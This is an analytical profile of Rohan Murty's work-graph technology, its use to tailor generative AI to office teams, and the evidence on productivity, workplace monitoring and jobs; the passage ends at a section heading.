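# Rohan Murty on generative AI, jobs and white-collar work

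## Who Rohan Murty is, and what he measured in offices before ChatGPT

Rohan Murty is a computer scientist and entrepreneur whose companies record and analyse how office teams use software. He co-founded the first, Soroco, in 2014. A later company, Workfabric AI, uses the same kind of record to fit AI systems to particular teams. His work bears on how generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images or other content on request) will affect white-collar work and workers, a question that became pressing after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Murty describes AI as a partner to office workers, and he expects it to be useful where someone has taught it how a given team works. He reached that view after years of studying offices, much of it before ChatGPT existed.

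Murty grew up in India, earned his first degree at Cornell and finished a doctorate in computer science at Harvard in 2011. He had planned since boyhood to become a professor but changed his mind midway through his academic job interviews, according to Hahn (2026), in *Better Together*, a profile for Harvard's graduate school. After three more years of research posts at MIT and Harvard, he started Soroco with two other computer scientists, Arjun Narayan and George Nychis. They first asked whether they could build "automated consultants" with AI. His father is N. R. Narayana Murthy, co-founder of the Indian outsourcing company Infosys. Their surnames differ only by an "h", so it is easy to credit one man with the other's opinions. In late 2022 Rohan Murty owned 1.45% of Infosys, then worth about $80 billion, according to NDTV's *The Ambitious Business Plan Of Narayana Murthy's Son, Rohan Murty*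 (2022).

A task is one piece of work, such as checking an invoice against an order. A job is the bundle of tasks an employer pays one person to do. Automation means a machine does a task in a person's place, and augmentation means a machine helps a person do it better or faster. Automation and augmentation can be hard to tell apart from the outside. If software takes over a clerk's routine invoice checks, she may spend the freed hours on disputed bills, or her employer may decide four clerks can now do the work of five. Most generative AI tools for offices run on a large language model, an AI model trained on vast amounts of text. An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, using software as a worker would.

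### The factory comparison

Murty told Hahn that manufacturers have had a detailed, scientific way of improving production for more than a century, and that offices have had nothing like it. The NDTV profile, syndicated and dated 2 November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT's release, compared Soroco's methods to those Toyota used decades earlier to remove waste from car making. Murty said in it that Soroco "has built the white-collar equivalent."

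Microsoft, IBM and SAP had already tried this with similar products, sold as "task mining", but NDTV noted that they had struggled to reduce office inefficiency by much. Murty's answer was that Soroco could map patterns across whole teams. He has also more or less conceded a weak point in the analogy. A car plant can count cars and defects, but in an office, he told an interviewer for Business Today's *'We invented DNA sequencing for offices'* (2022), the time someone spends on an activity has no direct relationship to the outcome. A manager therefore learns very little from knowing that someone spent five hours in an email program.

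Soroco began by trying to automate office work rather than understand it. "We'd built something where we could automate what 250 people could do," Murty recalled in an article excerpted on the website of Everest Group, a research firm. According to IIM Indore, an Indian business school, he argued in a talk there in March 2016 that machines should do the monotonous, rule-following work, and that hiring by India's five largest technology companies would fall drastically. By January 2022 Soroco was selling its main product, Scout, as a way to find "15% savings within 48 hours" across a company, with automation as one of several remedies.

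### From clicks to a work graph

Scout uses interaction data, meaning records of which programs people open, in what order, and what they look up or copy. It builds what Murty calls a work graph from these records. Soroco's *What is a work graph?* defines the term as a connected sequence of steps that teams take to get work done, or more simply a map.

A clerk might open an emailed invoice, copy the supplier's number into an accounting program, look up the order in a spreadsheet and approve payment. Scout can record these steps only after an administrator at her company puts the three programs on an approved list. For programs not on the list, Scout logs only the total time the team spends in them.

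A small program on the clerk's computer then logs each action as an "event". *User Guidance Through Process Discovery*, a patent application by Nychis, Murty and Bello Medina (2026), lists what an event may contain: the program's name, the screen's title, the button or field she used, how long the interaction lasted, and phrases visible on the screen. A click often changes the screen, removing the evidence of what the user was looking at, so the method in an earlier patent, *Systems and methods for discovering automatable tasks* (Kim, Qadir and colleagues, 2020), briefly delays the screen update while the software gathers that information. Murty is among the inventors on both.

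The result is a long stream of unlabeled events. Nothing in it marks where one invoice ends and the next begins, and the clerk may have answered two messages in between. Murty and his co-inventors have patented several ways around this. In *Systems and methods for automated process discovery*, Qadir, Murty and colleagues describe a teaching mode that a user switches on before performing the process once, and the software captures the steps and displays them. In a second patent with the same title, Qadir and colleagues describe software that stores a "signature" for each process, made up of features that each have a frequency and a weight. The software calculates how similar a window of consecutive events is to the signature, and counts the window as an instance of the process if the similarity is high enough.

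The 2026 application replaces the hand-made signature with a language model. The software writes each event out as a line of text, and the model turns that line into a list of numbers, e. The software scales these lists to a common size and combines those in a window into a weighted average:

v = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The weights w depend on how long each event lasted or how recent it was. Two windows with similar values of v probably show the same process, even if two clerks went about it a little differently. (Patents set out what inventors want to protect, so they are a guide to the method and not a manual for the product. This application also came years after the studies described below.)

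Once the software has found many instances of a process, it can draw them as a graph, with activities as points and their usual order as lines between them. Pooling the data is useful because it shows whether 50 people do a piece of work in one way or in 500, which Murty likened to DNA sequencing. Soroco reports that one pharmaceutical company used work graphs from more than 15 countries to catalogue 35,000 tasks, 900 processes and 42,000 variants.

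### Two studies of office teams

Murty's best-known measurement concerns switching between programs. "How Much Time and Energy Do We Waste Toggling Between Applications?", which he published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022 with Sandeep Dadlani and Rajath B. Das, covered 20 teams with 137 users at three Fortune 500 companies for up to five weeks, according to HFS Research's *The Phil Fersht Radio Show*. DiSabatino (2022), reporting on the article, writes that the average user switched between programs and websites nearly 1,200 times a day and that each switch took a little over two seconds. That came to just under four hours a week, or about 9% of annual working time.

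Twelve hundred switches a day make 6,000 in a five-day week. At two seconds each, they take three hours and 20 minutes. At 2.3 seconds, they take three hours and 50 minutes, which fits "just under four hours". Those totals are 8.3% and 9.6% of a 40-hour week, so the published 9% falls between them. The headline figure depends heavily on the small amount of time lost per switch, and if that were one second instead of two, the total loss would be half as large.

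The figure of two seconds per switch is the part most open to argument. Software can time the pause between someone's arrival in a program and the next click, but calling the pause "reorientation" is an interpretation. The person may have been reading, or thinking about the customer's problem. Some switching is also part of the work, since checking an invoice against an order requires looking at both. But two seconds may be too low. The article cites research in psychology and neuroscience which finds that constant switching is mentally taxing, and a worker who loses concentration may be slowed well after the first click. I would trust the count of 1,200 switches, or one every 24 seconds of an eight-hour day, more than the 9%.

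A larger number from the same article has also been misreported. At one consumer-goods company, an employee would switch between programs and windows more than 3,600 times a day. Outlook India's promotional piece *How work graph, a new technology by Soroco, is changing the way* presents this as the figure for "an average user", but it is three times the study's average.

The second study measured how much managers know about their teams' work. "Do You Know How Your Teams Get Work Done?", an article to which Murty contributed, reported it in *Harvard Business Review* in December 2021. The study covered 14 teams with 283 employees at four Fortune 500 companies, according to the abstract of a talk by Murty and Nychis, Digital Scholarship Group's *Industry Seminar*. On average, managers did not know or could not remember 60% of the work their teams did, and one manager could describe only 4%.

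A percentage like that depends on the list researchers use to score the manager. If the list splits work finely, a manager who says "they process refunds" will score badly even while understanding the team well. The list also has gaps. The speakers say the work graph covers "upwards of 75%" of a team's day, so it may miss as much as a quarter. Still, 60% is a big gap, and a finer or coarser list probably wouldn't eliminate it. The gap matters for what Murty later said about AI, because a company that cannot describe its own work will have trouble automating it.

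Neither study used a random sample. The researchers studied a handful of very large companies that gave them access, so the results may not apply to a small firm, a hospital or a government office. The researchers also had something to sell. Dadlani was chief digital officer of Mars, a Soroco customer, until shortly before the NDTV profile appeared, and the switching article advises business leaders to invest in a work graph. The counts may still be right, but outsiders have good reason to want someone else to repeat them.

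Both studies also leave out employment. A company that recovered the full 9% could take on more work with the same staff, let people go home earlier, or cut roughly one post in eleven, and an outsider couldn't tell from a log of clicks which it would choose. Soroco's current work graph page lists "Improve labor costs by optimizing teams and processes" among the product's uses, so job cuts are a plausible choice.

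### The worry about monitoring

Software that logs clicks all day looks a lot like surveillance. Amardeep Modi, an analyst at Everest Group, told NDTV that Soroco could meet resistance from employees who feel threatened by scrutiny of how they work. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Management at Work*, published by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, classifies tracking online or device activity as workplace surveillance, which it describes as a serious risk to privacy, worker autonomy and human rights.

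Murty replies that Soroco looks at teams, not individuals. He told Hahn that the company studies how people and machines interact while "keeping things anonymous, without tracking who does what". He told Business Today that the aim was to examine the parts of office work that employees are subjected to and cannot control, so that managers can fix them. This approach differs from software that ranks employees by keystrokes.

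Soroco's own documents support a narrower version of the claim. According to its *Scout Privacy Policy*, the company collects each user's name, email address, location, role, department and team at registration. In approved programs, Scout records the pages people visit, the fields they click and the inputs they type. It does not capture passwords and usernames by default, and users can pause it at any time, but approved Soroco engineers and analysts can see the raw data. The policy is inconsistent about whether Scout "will attempt removal" of sensitive material or scrubs it automatically. In the clause on automatic scrubbing, Soroco also acknowledges that Scout may still capture some personal data, which the company will erase on request. Yet its work graph page advertises "zero risks" of exposing personal information. The documents also differ on consent. On the older version of the work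 graph page, Soroco says users must explicitly approve each program, but under the privacy policy only administrators can add or remove programs, and users can only request changes.

So only the finished map is anonymized. The recording behind it starts with identifiable people, and even the map may not hide them well. Harvard University's *Privacy Principles Companion Guide* (2025) cautions that people can be identified from outside information even when a data set contains no names. Soroco offers work graphs for teams as small as five, and its *Scout Data Privacy FAQ* says it classifies the data by location, role, team and department. If only one person on a team of five handles refunds, a manager who knows this could identify that person without seeing a name.

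Better anonymity would not settle Modi's point. Employees can feel threatened even if no one singles them out, because a map of how the whole team works also shows which tasks a machine might do instead. NDTV's profile describes one Soroco customer, a global pharmaceutical firm that was slow to handle orders, rebates and returns. Scout found the steps that took the most manual work, and Soroco recommended automating them at several sites. Soroco says processing time fell by 75% and complaints dropped steeply. The profile does not mention what happened to the people who had been doing those steps by hand.

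## What he reports from companies that adopted generative AI

Murty's main evidence on generative AI comes from a team that writes contracts at a Fortune 500 retailer. *Teach AI to Work Like a Member of Your Team* (Murty, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the retailer gave the team an AI tool running on a widely used large language model. Company leaders expected the tool to speed up the work by summarizing documents, answering questions about them and comparing contracts, but the team's output did not change. Murty wrote the article, which *Harvard Business Review* published in April 2025, with Ravi Kumar S, chief executive of the IT services company Cognizant, and two colleagues from his own companies, Hemanth Yamijala and George Nychis.

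### The supplier-contracts team

To draft a new contract for a supplier, people on the team would:

1. log in to several systems;
2. retrieve the supplier's details, analyze them and vet them;
3. review the supplier's quotes and the terms negotiated with similar suppliers;
4. examine any relevant order history;
5. write the contract by hand, working in everything they had found.

The tool could help with only part of the fifth step. It drew largely on public text from the internet, so it could produce a boilerplate contract, but it lacked the details of any particular supplier. People still had to do the first four steps and then spend considerable time reworking the boilerplate. The tool may have saved so little because a contracts team presumably has templates already.

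Murty and his co-authors compare the tool to a new hire who doesn't know how the team works or where it keeps its information. The comparison is fair, although a new hire can ask colleagues about these things.

### Reverse mechanistic localization

Murty and his colleagues call their remedy reverse mechanistic localization. They break down how a team works, then use what they find to adapt the AI model. This reverses a common research approach, in which researchers try to understand a model by taking it apart and describing its workings in human terms.

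They began with a work graph, which the retailer was already building by recording the contracts team's work. It held two months of activity and showed how people looked up a supplier, which cross-checks they made and how they pulled material from different sources into Excel files. It also included habits that a written procedure might leave out, such as checking whether a supplier had a poor credit rating.

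Murty and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, training it further on the team's work patterns and on data such as supplier information. After that, the tool's first drafts included details of the supplier and took account of factors such as its credit rating, so people had less to add.

The last step is ongoing, because someone has to keep updating the work graph and the model as teams take on suppliers in new countries and as software and priorities change. The contracts team also comments on the drafts, and the company uses the comments for further training. In one example, the comment was that a contract did not properly reflect what a supplier's poor credit rating implied. A log of clicks can show that people check the rating before they write the payment terms, but it can't easily show how a bad rating should change those terms, so someone on the team had to explain that.

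### How the two results fit together

With the adapted tool, the team's manual effort in drafting each contract fell by more than half, and it finished nearly 30% more contracts in a given time. People still reviewed and verified the drafts, but with far fewer rounds of revision. The general tool had not changed output, so the increase should be about the same whether measured from before or just after that tool was introduced.

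It may seem odd that halving the effort did not double the output. The likely reason is that drafting takes up only part of the time a contract needs. Call that part f, and suppose the adapted tool halves it while everything else takes as long as before. Throughput then rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − f/2)

Setting this equal to 1.3 gives f ≈ 0.46, so if a contract used to take ten hours, about 4.6 of them went on drafting. Halving those saves 2.3 hours, so the contract now takes 7.7, and 10 / 7.7 is 1.3. The other 5.4 hours might go on negotiation and approvals, which the tool did not speed up. This is an illustration, not the authors' calculation, and they do not report f. If the tool cut drafting effort by 60% instead of 50%, f would be about 38%.

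The two figures are therefore compatible, but they don't rule out other explanations. If drafting took 80% of the team's time, halving drafting time would let the same people finish 67% more contracts. A rise of only 30% would mean that over a fifth of the team's hours had gone to other work, the team had shrunk, or the retailer had no more contracts to write. The paper gives no headcount for the team before or after the change.

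### Other explanations for the gain

A 30% gain is plausible and would matter to any manager, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the work graph. The figure comes from comparing one team with itself at two different times, and other things may have changed in between. People had more practice with the AI tool by the end, and a retailer's contract work probably has busy and slow seasons.

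The timing makes the seasonal worry more serious. At an investor event in June 2026, Murty said that he and Kumar met to discuss the idea in October 2024 and had a working deployment at a Fortune 500 company a few months later (transcript in Cognizant, 2026). If that company was the retailer, the adapted tool could only have been running for a few months before the article appeared. A seasonal rush could explain some of the rise in output over so short a period, but it would not explain why each contract took less effort.

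The supplier data alone could explain much of the improvement after fine-tuning. The model received that data, which the general tool had lacked, at the same time as a record of how the team worked. A company can connect an AI tool to its supplier database without recording anyone's clicks, so if the data produced most of the improvement, the retailer could have had much of the benefit without a work graph. Murty told the investors that, as far as he knew, this was the first documented case of the value of context inside a company. Companies were already connecting language models to their own documents by then, so his claim holds only if "context" means a record of how people work.

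Murty and colleagues tell executives that a tailored approach can significantly reduce error rates, but they give no error rate for the contracts. They also don't say what two months of recording, the fine-tuning and the upkeep cost, so a reader can't work out whether the retailer gained more than it spent.

### Thirty companies, and two that looked the same

Murty and his co-authors cite their own survey of 30 companies in various industries to show that the retailer's disappointment was common. Respondents said that general AI tools often failed to help with the specific tasks in a team's workflow. Tools designed for a field such as finance or HR did not add enough value either, because they did not fit the organization or team. Users regularly found that tools "did not work" or "were too generic".

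The authors do not explain how they chose the companies, who answered for each one, what they asked or how many of the 30 gave each answer. The 30 include the contracts team, so the survey partly overlaps with the case it supports. If the other 29 were customers or prospects of Soroco, they would already have been looking for help. Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way on an evenly split question. The survey is more useful as a collection of complaints than as a measure of how often AI tools fail.

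Cognizant reported something similar from its own research in March 2026. Businesses named generic, off-the-shelf AI as a leading reason to reject a provider, but the three biggest challenges they reported in adopting AI were regulatory and compliance concerns, difficulty showing a return on investment, and the lack of a clear strategy. A missing work graph might contribute to the difficulty showing a return, but it has little to do with compliance.

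Murty attributes the complaints to companies differing more than they appear to. "You could be two companies in the same industry, building the same products," he told Hahn, "but internally, you work in totally different ways." Murty and Kumar (2026) illustrate this with two large sellers of technology services in *When everyone has the same AI models, context is the key*, first published by *Harvard Business Review* on 18 February 2026. The two companies compete for many of the same customers and have the same sales stages, forecasting schedule and executive reviews. Their sales processes look identical in their customer databases.

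The first company serves utilities, banks and public infrastructure, and its salespeople have grown cautious. They routinely pause a deal while the managers who would deliver the work check whether it is feasible. Technical staff compare staffing plans and past exceptions before committing, and lawyers and risk specialists join before the price is settled. An AI agent that had learned only from the customer database would see a deal sitting at one stage and might give the salesperson advice that is bad for this company, which is to move the deal along.

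That is a good argument for giving an agent local knowledge, but it does not show that local habits are worth keeping. Murty gave Hahn the example of an insurer whose staff settle claims in a hundred different ways, with various workarounds, a problem he would use Scout to diagnose. An AI trained on that insurer's records would learn the workarounds too. Murty and his co-authors call the contracts team's work graph "human-validated", but a record of what people did does not prove that they did it well. Someone has to decide which habits the AI should copy, and the number of people who share a habit is a poor guide.

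### Context as a product

Cognizant (2025) announced on 29 August 2025 that it would deploy 1,000 "context engineers" over the following year. They would collect a client's processes, rules and working habits and package them for AI agents, using ContextFabric, a Workfabric AI platform that supplies this material to agents while they run. The fine-tuning at the retailer changed the model itself, whereas ContextFabric changes only the information given to the model. The retailer's results therefore do not necessarily apply to ContextFabric.

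In the announcement, Murty also said that the platform had shown improvements in deployments at companies, such as "up to 3X higher accuracy" and "70% fewer hallucinations" (false statements that a model makes up), depending on the use and how the company set it up. The announcement does not describe the test design or identify the tasks, the number of trials, the model or what the agents had to work with before.

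Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the best result, a tripling, must come from a task that the agent got wrong at least two times in three without ContextFabric. Tripling could mean going from 30% to 90%, which would make the agent useful, or from 10% to 30%, which would still leave it wrong too often to use. The 70% cut in hallucinations could likewise mean going from ten false statements per hundred answers to three, or from 50 to 15, which few legal departments would accept.

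An absolute figure is more useful to a buyer. The AI developer Anthropic describes a different contracts system, which Cognizant built for a biopharmaceutical company. It helped cut contract review time by up to 40% and raised its accuracy in extracting information above 88%. From the accuracy figure, a manager can see that as many as 12 in every hundred extracted items may be wrong and that someone still has to look for the errors.

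### Cognizant's own sales force

At the June 2026 investor event, Murty demonstrated a larger use of the technology inside Cognizant. The system draws on emails, contracts, documents and conversations from across the company to suggest leads to each salesperson. In one example, with the customer's name changed, it found that a customer was scrutinizing its spending on software testers and wanted to cut engineering costs by 15%. It had combined separate details that employees in different countries had come across, some of them in a support ticket in Manila. It recommended that the salesperson pitch a Cognizant testing product.

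In a second example, the system detected signs of trouble with a software migration in São Paulo, suggested pausing it and drafted an email to the customer. Murty stressed that a person made the decision. He also said that Cognizant's entire global sales force was using the system and that this was not a pilot.

Kumar then told the audience that the system had generated roughly $200 million of additional sales pipeline, and he forecast $1 billion by the end of the year. Pipeline means possible deals, many of which may never close, and $200 million is about 1% of Cognizant's $20 billion annual revenue. Cognizant now advertises the $200 million figure on a page selling its AI services. Murty argued that the leads were new "by definition", because no one person had all the information behind them. But a good account manager might have heard about the 15% target in conversation a month later.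 Cognizant could find out how many leads were additional by withholding them from a random tenth of its salespeople and comparing sales. Neither man mentioned such a comparison.

The system is also in tension with Murty's assurances about anonymity. In the São Paulo example, it named two employees who might be able to help. Kumar said that managers staffing a project can ask it who is doing similar work and get a list of ten people. Murty told the investors that privacy safeguards were in place but did not describe them.

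### Who is reporting, and what a trial would add

Murty and his three co-authors all stood to gain from the contracts article. Soroco describes the story as a "live customer case study", Workfabric AI as its own spinoff and Cognizant as "our partner". Nychis co-founded Workfabric with Murty, and Yamijala directs engineering at Soroco. Kumar's company uses Workfabric's software and sells services that rely on it. At the investor event, Kumar estimated that AI agents could take on work that now costs large companies $4.5 trillion in labor, and he presented this as part of Cognizant's market.

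The American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted the article in June 2025 with a biography that wrongly calls Kumar president and deputy chief operating officer of Infosys, the company Murty's father co-founded. Because of that error, some readers will have missed Kumar's interest, which lies with a different company that does business with Workfabric.

People who sell a solution choose which cases to publish, so the retailer's results would look just as good even if the method had failed at nine other companies.

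A controlled trial would avoid most of these problems. The retailer could randomly assign each new contract to the general model, the same model with access to supplier records, or the model with both the records and the work graph. Comparing the first two versions would show how much the records help, and comparing the last two would show how much the work graph adds. Because all three would run at the same time, a busy season would affect them equally. However, people who see a well-organized draft may copy its structure when they later use another version, which would make the versions look more alike than they are. Assigning whole teams to each version would reduce this effect, but it requires many teams, which a company of Cognizant's size has.

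The trial would also need to count mistakes in finished contracts and observe how people review the drafts. In Fortune (2026), researchers described their field experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4, a much older model, on a business problem. They analyzed nearly 5,000 exchanges between the consultants and the AI and found that keeping a "human in the loop" covered three very different ways of working, with different effects on performance and skills. The contracts team may have checked every clause against the supplier's records or skimmed drafts that looked finished. Either would count as review, but skimming would increase throughput more.

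## What Murty says about tasks, jobs and the redesign of work

Reviewing AI drafts is one part of a broader division of labor that Murty and Cognizant's Kumar proposed in *The context advantage*, an essay that the World Economic Forum published on 1 July 2025. They argue that once all companies have AI, the way each company works will set it apart, and they want AI agents to learn that way of working from a work graph. Because the two men share the byline, a reader can't credit any one sentence to Murty alone. The essay also served as publicity for Cognizant, which reposted it a day later as *Why your company's collective ethos is the new AI frontier* (2025).

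### Who does which tasks

Under this proposal, an agent trained on the work graph retrieves information when a colleague needs it and handles routine variations by itself. It flags exceptions and complicated cases for a person, often suggesting a next step based on what the team did before. People keep what Kumar and Murty call "uniquely human tasks", such as navigating ambiguity, persuasion and collaboration. In an accounts department, the agent might match each invoice to its order and approve payment if the only difference was a standard delivery charge. If a supplier had billed for goods that arrived damaged, the agent would pass the invoice and correspondence to a clerk, who would phone the supplier.

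Kumar and Murty borrow the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven line between what AI does well and what it does badly. The line is uneven because how hard a task is for a person doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for AI. For example, a model might summarize a 200-page contract in seconds and then miscount its clauses. Kumar and Murty add that the line is unpredictable and constantly shifts as AI improves.

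That makes a fixed list of human tasks hard to defend. If no one can predict which tasks will stay human, no one can be sure that persuasion will. The authors also make their third example less clear-cut when they write that context turns AI into "a highly effective collaborator". Cognizant's sales system already drafts emails to customers, which is at least part of persuading them.

The list makes more sense as a snapshot of what people did better than AI in mid-2025. It could also be based on who can be held responsible rather than who is more able. A supplier in a dispute may want to deal with a person it can hold to a promise, and that could stay true however good AI becomes. At the 2026 investor event, Murty emphasized having a person make the decision, which would fit this reasoning, but he and Kumar don't make that argument in the essay.

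They also expect the agent to learn from the work graph where people usually need to step in, but a record of people working without AI shows only where people needed help. Suppose clerks always ask a manager about refunds over $500. An agent that copies them will do the same, even if it could handle larger refunds safely. It could do more harm by failing to ask when it should. If every clerk knows at a glance that two similar names belong to different suppliers, no one stops to ask, and the record won't show that an agent might confuse them. Kumar and Murty recommend that companies keep recording work and adjusting the AI, which should catch some of these errors, but only if someone still checks the cases that look routine.

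### What he has said about jobs

Murty has said little in public about employment, and much of what people might attribute to him is other people's wording. In the Harvard profile of 23 March 2026, Hahn mentions fears that AI will displace workers, then writes in her own words, presumably based on their conversation, that Murty sees it as a partner rather than a rival. The profile's most direct statement about employment, that the technology is "not about replacing jobs", comes from Kumar. Murty's own quotations are about how useful AI can be to a team. He asks, "Can AI accelerate entire teams?" and whether it can be "a colleague you can rely on". In these quotations he doesn't say whether a faster team would keep all its members.

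Kumar's assurance is also hard to reconcile with his estimate, three months later, that AI agents could take on $4.5 trillion worth of labor. He may expect new work to make up for the lost jobs, since he mentioned "new categories of services" to Hahn, but that would be little comfort to someone whose present job disappears.

Murty and three co-authors make a similar claim in the 2025 article about the supplier-contracts team. They write that traditional automation often aims to replace human work, whereas their method is "a model of collaboration, not substitution". This describes the method's aim, not what happened to anyone's job. If the retailer had needed no extra contracts, the team's gain of nearly 30% would have let it produce the old number with about 77% of the staff time (1 ÷ 1.3), or roughly eight people out of ten. The other two could have lost their jobs even if the tool worked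 well alongside the eight who stayed.

More generally, if AI saves a share s of a team's time, the workload has to grow by s / (1 − s) to keep everyone as busy as before. Saving 10% requires 11% more work, saving 30% requires 43% more, and saving 50% requires 100% more. Whether "partner" is good news for employees therefore depends largely on how much more work the employer wants done, and Murty has not said what he expects.

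In 2016, Murty predicted a steep fall in recruitment by India's largest technology companies. In *How Much Time and Energy Do We Waste Toggling Between Applications?*, Murty, Dadlani and Das (2022) cautioned managers against simply adding people to cover for bad processes. Both remarks concern jobs that companies might never create, a loss that is harder to see than layoffs. But neither is a forecast for generative AI, because the 2016 prediction was about one industry and an earlier generation of automation, and the 2022 advice was about waste.

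Murty does not appear to have published a forecast of how many jobs generative AI will destroy or create, or to have given a long interview on the subject between 2023 and 2026, though a less prominent outlet may have carried one. Interviewers may have asked him about other things, so his silence is not evidence of optimism or pessimism.

His father, N. R. Narayana Murthy, has been more direct. Bhardwaj (2026), in *We need to turn AI from a job eliminator*, reports his call to make AI create jobs rather than eliminate them. He said that India must focus on creating higher-value employment, modernizing old computer systems and developing affordable AI for fields such as healthcare and agriculture. The story appeared on 6 December 2026, and someone searching carelessly could easily attribute the father's remarks to his son.

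The partnership with Cognizant has at least produced a new kind of work. Murty called the plan for 1,000 context engineers "a bold signal of where the services industry is headed". But Cognizant said it would use training to develop the necessary skills across its existing business lines, so many of the 1,000 may be current employees in new roles, and the number is not a count of added jobs.

### How much to redesign

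Murty told Hahn that data on how people work can help leaders decide whether to train staff, invest in technology, automate something or redesign a process. He is warier of redesign in the World Economic Forum essay, where he and Kumar write that a company that starts from a "blank slate" generic model and tries to redesign every workflow "risks stripping away winning cultural DNA". They would rather the company start from what it already does well and improve on it.

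The two positions are compatible if a company redesigns selectively. It would record how its teams work, find a process that goes badly, change it and record the results. The insurer with a hundred ways of settling claims shows why the recording comes before the change. Some of those variants might exist because a regional law requires an extra check, and others because a program crashes when a customer has a long name. A manager who imposed one new procedure on everyone would get rid of both.

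Murty's attitude to variation is less clear. In 2022 NDTV listed standardization among Soroco's remedies, but by 2025 he and Kumar were urging leaders to embrace their companies' "strategic heterogeneity". These views can coexist, because in 2022 Soroco looked for variation between people doing the same work, while in 2025 Murty praised differences between companies. A company might want all its salespeople to pause risky deals for review even though its competitors don't.

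Kumar and Murty suggest capturing the patterns of "high-performing teams" to find habits worth keeping, but a company could not identify those teams from a work graph alone. It would also need data on results, such as complaints, errors or renewed contracts.

A company that starts from current practice may also speed up steps it should abolish, a risk that he and Kumar don't discuss. The contracts team gathered supplier details from several systems and combined them in Excel. An AI tool trained on those habits can gather the details faster. Most of the gathering would be unnecessary if suppliers kept their own details up to date in one place, but no record of past work would contain that option.

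Murty and colleagues blame the disappointing results of generic AI on its lack of context. They compare these results to the economist Robert Solow's remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. But a common explanation for the slow payoff from computers is that companies first used them to speed up old procedures and gained more after reorganizing their work. If generative AI follows the same pattern, keeping too closely to current workflows could delay the larger gains. Kumar and Murty's warning is plausible but untested, because they give no example of a company that redesigned everything and lost what it did well.

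### The shift after ChatGPT

Murty's interest in automating office work goes back at least to 2013, when he started Infosys's automation effort, according to Entrepreneur's *Rohan Murty's Tryst with Coding, Mentors and Beyond*. By late 2022 he mostly talked about showing managers what they could not see. He told NDTV that management is commonly "pitted against the team doing the work" and that Soroco helped align the two. Business Today's interview, published on 6 December 2022, has a similar theme, that managers would use the data to give people a better experience at work, which would make them more productive. The write-up does not mention generative AI, but that means little because ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier.

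In 2023 Fortune India's *Charting the 'Work Graph' at Soroco* described the work graph as a platform and Scout as the main product built on it. The article mentioned ChatGPT only because ChatGPT and Scout both used the transformer, a design for AI models that learn from sequences such as text. Scout was already on sale before ChatGPT existed.

The clearer break came with Workfabric AI. Soroco's *Authored by CXOs for CXOs*, a page promoting the contracts article, calls the company "a new spinoff from Soroco", so it was founded by about spring 2025, though Soroco gives no exact date. Murty told Hahn that he and his partners had realized they could use Soroco's technology for the "last-mile grounding of AI models inside organizations", which means fitting a general model to one company. Hahn says the agents go through an onboarding period, like new coworkers, before they join a team. By August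 2025 Murty was Workfabric's chief executive. Soroco's *AI that Shapes the Future of Work* now lists him as founder and chairman, with Munjal Jhala as chief executive.

Murty may have changed his mind about office work, or he may have applied an old idea to a new technology. One remark suggests he did change his mind. In 2023 he told Fortune India that Soroco's product was "horizontal" and "goes across companies and learns patterns", whereas by 2026 he was stressing how differently two similar companies can work. But "horizontal" may only have meant that Soroco could sell the product in any industry, and he told Hahn that the work on Scout had taught him how much companies differ.

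The evidence that he kept the same idea is stronger. Workfabric relies on the kind of record Soroco was already collecting, and in both 2022 and 2026 he suggested automation and better technology, among other remedies. Soroco still advertises Scout as a way to map "the friction that slows teams". ChatGPT also gave him a commercial reason to talk about context, because companies were buying AI tools that disappointed them and he already had a product that might help.

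Selling context widely may conflict with his point about how much companies differ. Cognizant wants its context engineers to produce reusable "context packs" and templates for particular industries, yet the contracts article reported that even tools tailored to fields such as finance or HR were not specialized enough. A template could still save time if someone adapts it to each team.

The change in how companies use the work graph may matter more to employees than any change in Murty's thinking. In 2022 managers used the graph to decide what to change, which might mean training or better software. Since 2025 companies have also used it to teach AI agents to do part of the work it describes. A clerk whose habits go into the graph is helping to train a system that will take over some of her tasks, and Murty has not said publicly what she should get in return.

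## How his view fares against outside evidence on jobs

Murty has said little about employment, but he and his co-authors make claims about AI at work that outsiders can check. They argue that general AI tools disappoint when they lack context, that fitting the tools to a team raises its output, and that the fitted tools help workers instead of replacing them. Outside evidence from 2026 generally supports the claim about context. It mostly supports the claim about replacement for people who already have office jobs, but much less so for people looking for their first one.

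### General tools without context

In early 2026 Banque de France, the French central bank, surveyed some 7,000 firms about generative AI. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using it, but only 31% of the users had already seen productivity gains, according to Genre and Parpais (2026). Most relied mainly on general-purpose tools, especially for support work such as administration and sales, according to *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (Banque de France, 2026), the French edition of the same article. Genre and Parpais conclude that the main challenge is now less to adopt AI than to use it to improve how a firm works. Murty would agree, and Genre and Parpais, unlike him, have no software to sell. But some of these firms were only experimenting, so a lack of context is just one possible reason why many had not yet seen gains.

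For *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) and colleagues at MIT studied more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing, interviewing technical leaders, managers and workers. The most mature projects tackled a problem the company had before generative AI, combined several technologies, and often depended on feedback from people who knew the process well. Such feedback resembles the contracts team's comments on its AI drafts, but it doesn't require a work graph, since an expert can also give it in a meeting.

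*What is really happening to jobs*, a research review from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, cites two experiments in which AI sped up work. In one, programmers finished tasks 56% faster with an AI coding tool. In the other, young lawyers did legal work such as drafting contracts more quickly. These results may not contradict Murty, because an experimenter usually hands people the material they need, whereas four of the five steps in the retailer's contracts work were finding and checking it.

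A study of Kenyan entrepreneurs in the same review supports his view better. Less-skilled entrepreneurs who used an AI assistant earned lower revenues and profits than those without one, apparently because they were more likely to act on generic advice that didn't suit their business. Better performers got more tailored suggestions from the same tool. The context that made the difference came from the entrepreneurs' own judgment, not from a record of their work.

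### Faster programmers and slower releases

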